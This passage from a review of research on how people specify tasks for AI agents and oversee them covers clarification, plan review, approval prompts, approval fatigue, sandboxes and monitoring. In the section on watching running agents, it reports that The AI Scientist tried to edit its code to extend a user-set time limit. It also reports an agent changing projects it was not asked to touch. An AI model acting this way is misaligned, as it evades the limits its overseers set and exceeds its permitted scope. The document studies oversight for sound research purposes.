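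The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their searches used fewer words from the user's question and more that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, which suggests that they filled the gaps from their training. When they did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Stating it in the finished report did not prevent lower scores. In three of the four conditions, scores fell further in these cases than when the agent had noticed nothing, perhaps because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the gaps an agent notices are the more serious ones.

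People also make assumptions without saying so. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations between people working together on a task and found that they rarely asked about ambiguous wording. They acted on a guess instead, although leaving an ambiguity unresolved often meant they had to ask later. When two people work on a task together, the speaker may see a wrong guess as it happens, but someone who receives only a finished report does not.

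### Not knowing what to ask for

People sometimes leave details out of a request because they never thought of them. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of asking a language model to "Write a toast for Taylor". A more useful request would mention that Taylor is the speaker's best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, and that the toast should last about five minutes, include some humor and wish Taylor well on the golf course. Someone who has never given a toast may not realize that they can choose how long it is and whether it includes humor.

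Subramonyam and colleagues call this problem the *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between a person's first, rough intention and a request that anticipates what the model can do with it. The person may not know which tasks the model can perform, how to word the instruction, or what to expect from the output. Menus and buttons help with all three by showing what a program can do, which an empty text box does not. The gulfs of execution and evaluation do not fully describe the problem, because designers who used those ideas mostly assumed people had already formed an intention.

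Typical signs are a generic first result followed by a series of vague corrections. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, quote a participant who wanted a text cut to about half its length. The model cut it to a fifth, and the participant could only add more adverbs to try to bring the length back. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge and calls for both better interfaces and models that understand users better.

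One remedy is to show people the choices. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that generates 30 versions of a text, analyzes the model's internal activity to find the main ways the versions differ, and turns up to three of these into sliders. For an urgent message to colleagues, the sliders were urgency, formality and directness. Each slider has sample text at both ends, so the writer can see what it does before moving it.

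An earlier test of this method compared the top two suggestions for each text with changes that people had independently asked for. About 73 percent of the suggestions matched one of those changes, but they covered only about 44 percent of what people had asked for. Writers would often be unable to make the change they wanted with the sliders alone, so the tool also lets them type in their own control.

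### Criteria that change

The third failure can happen even when someone describes what they want as fully as they can. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) presents a tool that helps people write tests for language model outputs. Its users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written them beforehand. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

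For example, an office manager might approve 20 AI-written replies to customers, then read one that apologizes three times and decide that one apology is enough. Some of the 20 approved replies may break this new rule. Criteria drift makes decisions inconsistent, because the manager rejects faults that they accepted earlier. The manager can check for it by grading a few of the early replies again at the end.

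Criteria drift also complicates the findings of Wen and colleagues, who treat the final wording of a question as what the researcher needed from the start. The researcher may have thought of some of the added details only after reading the first answer, in which case no earlier form or question could have collected them. A person who expects their criteria to change should ask for a small sample before the system produces the other 500 replies.

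### Selecting the object

Many corrections concern one part of a result, such as a word, a paragraph or a shape in a drawing. In a chat, the person has to describe the part and the change, and ask the system to leave everything else alone. Masson and colleagues built DirectGPT to remove most of this work. It was a layer on top of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023.

DirectGPT displays the text, computer program or drawing instead of a conversation about it. To replace a word with a synonym, the user selects the word and types "synonym". The interface prompts the model to rewrite only that word, giving it the rest of the passage as context, and then replaces the word with the output. Because the interface makes the replacement, the rest of the passage cannot change. Users can also drag an object into their instruction in place of a word like "this", reuse an earlier instruction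 by clicking a button, and undo any step.

Masson and colleagues tested DirectGPT with 12 people who had programming experience and had used ChatGPT before. Each person completed 12 editing tasks with DirectGPT and 12 with a copy of ChatGPT that used the same model.

| Average per task | DirectGPT | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Number of instructions | 1.9 | 3.7 |
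| Words per instruction | 6 | 20 |
| Participants' rating of how close they came to the target (out of 5) | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Share of tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 8 percent | 35 percent |

Selecting also made the results easier to check. When the chat version returned a whole rewritten passage, participants had to find out whether anything else had changed, which one called "basically impossible". For code, participants rated the results from both interfaces about equally close to the target, and some said that code is easy to refer to precisely in words.

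The test favored DirectGPT because three-quarters of the tasks were local edits. When the task was to change a whole text, such as putting it into the future tense, participants typed an instruction. Today's models also follow instructions better than GPT-3.5 did, so DirectGPT's advantage may now be smaller. But the guarantee that unselected text stays the same does not depend on how good the model is.

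### Controls and forms built from the request

Zhang and colleagues' system keeps the written request but turns parts of it into controls. In "Write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", the word "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter. Clicking a control highlights the parts of the output it influenced. Twelve people produced texts with this system and with ordinary prompting, and each text had to meet four requirements. The texts met an average of 3.61 requirements with the controls and 3.31 without them. Participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the new system and 4.08 with ordinary prompting, a much larger difference than the one in requirements met.

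The controls also had drawbacks. One participant couldn't make sense of a slider's intermediate settings until they had pushed it to its maximum to see what it did. Eight of the 12 participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. Five edited the sentence when no control existed for what they wanted.

The same system can expand a short request before carrying it out, so the user can edit a restatement of what the system is about to do. All 12 participants valued this, and one explained that revising is easier than creating. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, though, the system turns a request for three paragraphs comparing two phones into a request for a funny post on price and hardware with a table. The user had asked for none of these additions. The restatement lets the user see the system's assumptions while they are still easy to change, but someone who skims it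 will accept them.

An agent can also build a form for a single request. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), one agent first searches a database for options such as flights. A second agent works out which details only the user can decide and writes a form with a control for each. The form lists real flights and fills in the details the agents already have. In a survey of reviewers, the average number of exchanges fell from 3.4 with text to 1.2 with the form.

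A shorter conversation can still end in a wrong booking. The main tests used simulated users and gave each system three attempts at every task. A small model trained for this purpose made exactly the right change to the database in at least one attempt on 58 percent of the tasks, and the much larger Claude Opus 5 did so on 47 percent.

Such a form also contains only the questions the agent thought of. If the traveler has to arrive before noon and the form has no field for arrival time, they can fill in every field and still book the wrong flight. A box for anything else they want to mention lets them add that requirement.

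### Chat compared with graphical interfaces

Larger experiments have compared chat with conventional graphical interfaces. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 people who make decisions in industry answered questions about a factory's data. Some used a chatbot, and others used a dashboard of charts and tables. Each person completed three tasks of increasing difficulty.

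The chatbot users reported less mental effort overall, but this advantage and their advantage in speed shrank as the tasks became harder. On the easiest task, their accuracy was about 93 percent, compared with 86 percent for the dashboard users. On the hardest, it was 47 percent, compared with 50 percent for the dashboard users, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to these changes.

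Figliè and colleagues' explanation is that a dashboard helps with decisions that depend on comparing figures because it shows many at once, whereas a chatbot presents information one answer at a time. They recommend combining the two. On the hardest task, chatbot users found the work less demanding than dashboard users did, but they were no more accurate.

Dizon and colleagues gave 73 students 16 tasks in a program for managing a website's posts and users. One group used only the ordinary graphical interface, a second could also write requests to an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The third group averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 8.1 for the second and 10.0 for the first. But the groups did not differ significantly in speed, with averages of 47, 52 and 48 seconds. These times include writing the request, waiting for the assistant and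 checking the result.

The researchers had expected people to use the assistant less for risky operations, but found no clear sign of this. Students sent it slightly more messages per task when deleting something than when updating something. Counting messages is a crude measure, since people may have worded the risky requests more carefully. Even so, Dizon and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on users to limit risky requests, and should make the assistant's safeguards at least as strong as those in the graphical interface. Their program opened the affected page after the assistant made a change, so that students could see the result.

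Preferences are weaker evidence. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model respond to requests by creating a small interactive interface instead of a chat message. They report improvements of up to 72 percent in human preference. People may prefer such an interface because it makes checking easier, or because it looks more finished.

### Clarifying questions

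An assistant can also ask for missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they asked for. Clarification raised the estimated completion rate by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8.0 points when background information was unclear.

When the limits on how to do the task were unclear, completion rose by only 1.2 points, but compliance with those limits rose by 4.5 points. An agent that doesn't know about a spending limit can still finish the job, so an organization that measures only completed tasks will see little reason to have its agents ask about such limits.

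Language models often fail to ask for clarification even when they could. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked to respond. Giving the models relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that telling models to seek clarification was not enough, because they either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

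The software around a model may also affect how often it asks for clarification. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), one model asked three times as often in one coding program as in another. The researchers suspect this is because the first program gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but they have not tested this. Some products already ask fairly often. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls*, Claude pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones.

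Asking the user more questions does not always help. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user before starting programming tasks. Performance often leveled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the extra answers added irrelevant or unusable information. Real users would also have had to spend time answering. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, accounts for this by deducting 4 points out of 10 when an assistant's questions miss the most important unknown.

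Wen and colleagues recommend that an agent choose its questions by separating what it can find out for itself from what only the user knows. In the team meeting example, an agent with access to the calendars could check when Priya and the others are free next week, but not whether the manager wants to move one meeting or all of them. It could ask the manager, "Only this Thursday's meeting, or every Thursday from now on?" She could answer in a second, and she could easily have left out this detail in any of the three interfaces.

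## Reviewing plans and approving actions

An agent can understand a request and still carry it out in a way the person would have refused. This is easiest to correct before the agent does anything. The agent can show the person a plan, which lists the steps it intends to take, and wait for them to accept or change it. It can also pause before a single step and show an *approval prompt*, a request that the person allow or refuse that action.

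According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of the individual actions it asks permission for. These figures do not show whether users rejected the right plans and actions.

### Co-planning

In *co-planning*, the person and the agent work out the plan together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent asks about anything unclear in the request, then displays its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, or have the agent write a new plan. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan. If it later decides that the plan no longer works, it writes another and asks the user to approve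 it.

A plan can reveal a problem that the request does not. Suppose someone asks for a charger for their Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells the charger can correct the plan in a few seconds. Mozannar and colleagues chose to write plans in ordinary sentences because more people can read them than can read computer programs, although programs would have allowed more complicated plans.

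Twelve people tried the prototype on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, and one found this easier than writing a plan from scratch. But three said the agent had not incorporated their changes, so users still have to check that the agent follows the edited plan.

People also change their minds once they see some results, which a plan fixed at the start cannot allow for. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor for scientists in which planning and work alternate. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it from published papers. The researcher picks one, edits its steps, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the whole plan at once or pause after each step to correct the output,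 for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the system replaces them.

Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. Their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly between the two. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. Some ran one step at a time because an error in an early step would have wasted all the later ones.

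Most of these researchers gave every step to the agent, partly because the session was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and working out what was new about an idea. A short trial may therefore underestimate how much of a plan people want to do themselves.

### Does reviewing a plan make it better?

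A well-informed reviewer can improve an agent's work considerably. Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on 162 difficult questions with another AI model playing the user, commenting on plans and helping when the agent got stuck. The share of correct answers rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent. But this simulated user had a plan written by a person who had solved the question, and it had to supply the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks. Real users seldom have a correct plan to compare with the agent's.

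In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent that handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

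Participants' trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have done just as well. Among participants who could not edit, 79 to 97 percent trusted the flawed plans, depending on the plan. The plans were plausible, and working on them did not make people noticeably more skeptical.

Editing helped with one plan, which put two currency transactions into a single step even though the agent could take only one action per step. The agent always failed when people couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded 10 to 13 percent of the time when they could. But editing made the three correct plans worse on average. For the alarm task, the success rate was 89 to 95 percent without editing and 75 to 82 percent with it. Reviewing plans also increased people's mental effort, sense of time pressure and frustration.

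Other errors appeared only once the agent started work. The trip plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match it. Participants who could correct individual actions got this task right about 22 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the others. Users therefore need to be able to interrupt a running agent even when its plan is good.

The agent in this experiment used GPT-3.5, so its success rates are out of date. Participants also had to learn an unusual plan format, which probably caused some of the bad edits. The results about trust are more likely to still hold, because newer models also write plausible plans. Reviewers are most likely to improve a plan by adding what only they know, such as a deadline, a preferred shop or the reason for the task. They are less likely to improve technical steps they do not understand.

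### How people handle approval prompts

A high approval rate, such as Anthropic's figure of 97 percent, is not in itself a sign of carelessness. If 5 of every 1,000 requested actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent. A reviewer who approved everything would have almost the same approval rate but would miss all five dangerous actions.

Other evidence suggests that many people do click without reading. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests with less and less attention as they accumulate. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.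 These are self-reports, so inattention is probably more common than these figures indicate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

Many people turn approval prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Requiring approval would often have meant hundreds of prompts in a session.

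The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the early 2010s showing that few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens when installing an app. The research it cites also shows that people accept consent requests more automatically when the requests look familiar. Research on browser warnings from the same period found that some designs worked much better than others, so inattention is not inevitable.

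### A test with one dangerous command

To find out whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work with its coding agent. At some point in each session, the text of one ordinary approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

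They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI system that examines each proposed action and blocks those it judges to be destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published figures give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
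|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People added very little to the automated check. They caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Requiring both the check and a person to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline. But if the testers who reached 50 prompts were also those who clicked fastest from the start, part of the decline would come from the change in which testers were being measured.

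The trial has other limits. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the results do not show whether some people are reliably careful. Most importantly, Anthropic does not report the check's false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands it blocked. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless.

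Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to these groups. Some may have kept manual approval on because their work was riskier and would have led to more harm under either system. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

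Together, the two comparisons give good reason not to rely on users to approve every command, but they do not show that people are no longer needed. Anthropic has made the automated check the default for many users, but still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when those actions involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why plans may get more scrutiny

The simplest explanation for the 39 percent rejection rate is that users find more to object to in a plan than in an individual command. A plan contains many choices that depend on the user's taste, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. Most commands are routine, so users have little reason to refuse them.

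Users also review plans less often than they approve actions, and they do so when they are already thinking about the task. A request to approve an action comes partway through the work and interrupts whatever the user has since turned to. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, whereas refusing a command may stall a half-finished job.

Interfaces also differ in what they show users before asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, found that plans and previews of changed files gave users the most information to base a decision on. But most approval prompts in commercial products showed only a raw command on a single line.

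No experiment has separated these explanations, so it is unclear how much more attentive users would be if designers replaced prompts with plans. Rejecting more would not necessarily mean judging better, since participants in the study by He and colleagues edited plans that were already correct. A plan also omits many details. A user might accept the step "Book the flight" without knowing which card the agent will charge. If an agent can spend money, the user therefore needs some control over its individual actions even after accepting its plan.

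### What an approval prompt should show

A prompt should describe what an action will do. In 31 of the 290 reports about users' files, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A short command like "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains, which the user cannot see in the prompt.

People judge requests better when they can understand them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. People who reviewed each action individually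 refused about 60 percent of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones.

That is far better than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's trial, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the wording alone. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, seven of which were worth refusing. They also knew that their task was to supervise the agent, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get other work done.

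The prompt should also state whether the action can be undone, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. Deleting the only copy of a file is much more serious than deleting one that has a backup, even though the command is the same. A prompt that says "Delete 214 photos. No backup exists." gives the user a reason to stop, while "Run this command?" does not. The software has to check this itself rather than rely on the agent, because an agent that is wrong about what it is deleting may also be wrong about the backup.

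*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, an agent might read a confidential price list, copy some figures into a summary, and then ask to email the summary to a supplier. Emailing a supplier is normal, so the user can recognize the problem only if the approval prompt shows where the figures came from.

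Users also need to know what a refusal will do. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging a program, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limit he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an approach. For example, an agent told not to open a password file would still be free to find the password elsewhere, unless the user also ruled out everything that requires the password. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI also wanted an option besides yes and no that would let them change the plan when a prompt appeared.

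### Asking only about actions that cannot be undone

Designers also have to reduce the number of prompts, because better wording does not help people who have stopped reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an agent that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. With five hundred, the reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous request late in the list without thinking about it. The comparison comes from a mathematical model of reviewers' attention, not from a study of people, but it shows how each unnecessary question uses up attention as well as time.

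Magentic-UI decides when to ask for the user's approval based on whether an action can be undone. Its developers labeled every type of action in advance. The agent always asks before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and never asks before a harmless one, such as scrolling down a page. Clicking a button might open a menu or submit a payment, so a separate AI model decides whether each click needs approval.

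The 12 participants differed in which prompts they wanted. Six thought it unnecessary to approve items before they went into a shopping cart. Several wanted prompts for payments, and one wanted them for sending emails. Two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary, to avoid missing a decision.

The damage a mistake could do matters as well as how easily an action can be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that account for both. The software blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. This follows the same logic as Horvitz's rule that a system needs more certainty to act without asking when a mistake would do more harm.

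Software that asks for approval only before dangerous actions can misjudge which actions are dangerous. If it labels too many safe actions as dangerous, users again get too many prompts, and if it labels a dangerous action as safe, nobody gets a prompt to review it. Some actions are also only technically reversible. For example, an agent can delete a public post a minute later, but people may have already read it.

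### Fixing boundaries in advance

A designer can also limit what the agent can do, so that nobody has to judge each action. A *sandbox* is a closed-off area of a computer where an agent can work freely without reaching other files or systems. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reported that letting its coding agent act inside a sandbox without asking reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. If set up correctly, such a boundary works as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first.

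An agent may use its access to do more than the user asked. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed. Limiting its access to the one project would have prevented this.

Users can be reluctant to set firm boundaries. One group in Yan's experiment wrote its own rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

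This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of what the agent should not have done than the group that had to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead, so overly permissive rules did not cause most of the failures. The group reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did, so their sense of control did not reflect how well they were protected.

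Yan's experiment does not explain why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. Yan also recruited the groups slightly differently, adding extra participants to the rule-writing group later. The experiment does show that a rule like "ask me before spending money" sets no boundary and only leads to another prompt, whereas "never spend more than $400" settles the question in advance.

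A third group in the experiment had an automated check that approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants refused about 54 percent of the seven, compared with 60 percent for people who answered all 18 prompts. Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 therefore did not visibly improve judgment. The reduction may help more when people would otherwise face hundreds of prompts, but designers should not assume that people will read carefully just because they have less to read.

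### Undo, later review and sampling

If an action is easy to reverse, the agent can take it without asking first and let the person undo it. An email program might hold each message for a minute before sending it, and an agent that edits documents might save a copy before every change. The person isn't interrupted by an approval request and can judge an actual result instead of a description. But undo works only if the person notices the problem in time, and it is less useful when the agent has taken several more steps that depend on the mistake.

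People can also review the agent's work after it finishes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52 percent of practitioners said they did this. It suits work that has no effect until someone uses it, such as a draft report. Once an agent has made a payment or sent a message, a reviewer can only find the damage and perhaps prevent a repeat.

When there is too much work to review, people can check a random sample. A sample shows roughly how often the system makes mistakes, but it will miss most individual ones. Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's decisions are wrong and that the reviewer recognizes every error. The chance of finding at least one wrong decision in a random sample of 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would need to check about 149 decisions. Sampling is also a poor safeguard against rare disasters, because a single catastrophic action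 will probably not be in the sample.

### Loosening review in stages

An organization can start with close review and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. As reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, physicians oversee it in three stages:

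| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot also limits the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled or addictive drugs, and changes to a patient's treatment plan. Such limits prevent some of the worst mistakes, though a mistake within them can still do harm.

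The staged design avoids asking a physician to approve thousands of similar prescriptions one by one, a task in which approval tends to become automatic. It also gives errors time to surface before review becomes lighter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends this general approach, arguing that people should give AI systems more freedom to act only as far as there is evidence that the systems' authority is limited, that someone will detect failures, and that recovery is safe.

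However, a hundred patients provide only limited evidence. If the system made a serious error for 1 patient in 100, there would be a 37 percent chance that no such error occurred among the first 100. At 1 patient in 500, the chance would be 82 percent. A first stage with no serious errors could rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. It would also be weak evidence if physicians had stopped reading the prescriptions closely. The organizers could test for this by placing a few known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases and measuring whether physicians catch them.

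### Choosing a checkpoint for each action

Most agents need several kinds of checkpoint, because a single task mixes harmless actions with serious ones. For a travel assistant that books business trips, a reasonable arrangement might look like this:

| Action or decision | Checkpoint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flights | None | It changes nothing |
| Settling the airports, the latest arrival time and the preferred airline | Plan | The traveler knows these things and the agent does not |
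| Reserving a seat that the traveler can cancel free of charge for 24 hours | Undo, with a message giving the deadline | A mistake costs nothing if the traveler notices it in time |
| Buying a ticket that the airline will not refund | Approval prompt showing the price, arrival time and card | Nobody can reverse it cheaply |
| Charging a personal card or exceeding the budget | Fixed boundary | The company never wants it to happen |
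| Choosing among similar flights, over many trips | Monthly sample | Each mistake is small, but a pattern of them would be expensive |

With this arrangement, the traveler reads one short plan and answers one prompt per trip. Long and Chilton imagine an agent that charges a traveler's personal card after the company account expires. In this setup, that agent couldn't pay and would have to ask for another way to do so.

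## Watching running agents and stepping in

Plans, prompts and fixed boundaries cover the problems that somebody foresaw. Between checkpoints, an agent may work alone for many minutes and misread a file, repeat a failing step or reach the goal in a way its user would not accept. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the final results would not have known about this.

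To step in at the right moment, a person has to know what the agent tends to get wrong, see enough of its work to recognize a problem, and have controls that change what it does. Passi and Singh found that the companies building agents put more effort into the controls than into helping people learn the agent's weaknesses or follow its work, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of that work.

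### The vigilance decrement

A person can watch the agent to catch problems but, as Bainbridge noted, people's attention lapses when little is happening. The longer people watch for rare events, the less able they are to detect them, which is called the *vigilance decrement*.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces vigilance research to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people spend more than two hours watching a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They noticed fewer of the jumps as time went on. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, this decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and it comes earlier in harder tasks.

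Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two possible reasons why people miss more signals the longer they watch: they may become worse at telling a real signal from everything else, or more reluctant to report one. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the share of signals people detect isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Suppose a reviewer catches nine of ten errors in the first half hour and six of ten in the second. If her false alarms also fall from ten to two, she has probably become more reluctant to report problems, and a reminder that errors are still occurring may help. If she still raises ten false alarms, she has become worse at recognizing errors, and a break or a clearer display may help more.

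An agent's log is harder to watch than Mackworth's clock because the reader has to understand each step to know whether it is wrong. The clock experiments are a good reason not to make someone read hundreds of mostly correct steps as they appear, although we can't use them to predict how many errors a person would miss in a log. Software can check for anything it can measure, such as a rising bill, a repeated error or a departure from the approved plan, and alert the person. A display that reveals errors the software cannot recognize is much harder to design.

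### What to show: a case from a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex did ordinary research tasks. They distinguish *steering* an agent before it starts, *monitoring* it while it runs, and *auditing* its work afterwards. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so we can learn from its experience what a useful display might contain, but not how well people supervise agents as they run.

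In one task, the agent had to work out from video when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked the analysis with a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, Ryo would know at a glance, before the agent labeled any steps, that something had gone wrong.

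Passi and Singh recommend this kind of display, which they call "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency". It shows a few signs that let a person recognize a failure while they can still act on it. A complete record is often too long for this. In another study they describe, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

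Ryo's plot would miss some errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs, and the two lines still alternate. A designer choosing a sign for people to watch therefore also has to ask which errors wouldn't change it. In this case, comparing a few labels with the video would reveal the shift.

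Another agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging those. The fly it used happened to move at about the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the team found the error only by auditing how the agent had reached the result. A display showing "flies included: 1" would have revealed the error during the run.

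More detailed instructions could have prevented some of these errors, but the team disagreed about how much detail to give. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made it process more text, which cost more. The team also worried that a very detailed prompt would contain most of the solution, so a success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Ordinary users have a similar problem, since spelling out every step means doing much of the work they wanted to hand over.

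### How developers supervise agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used agents at work. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight.

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What they found difficult |
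|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
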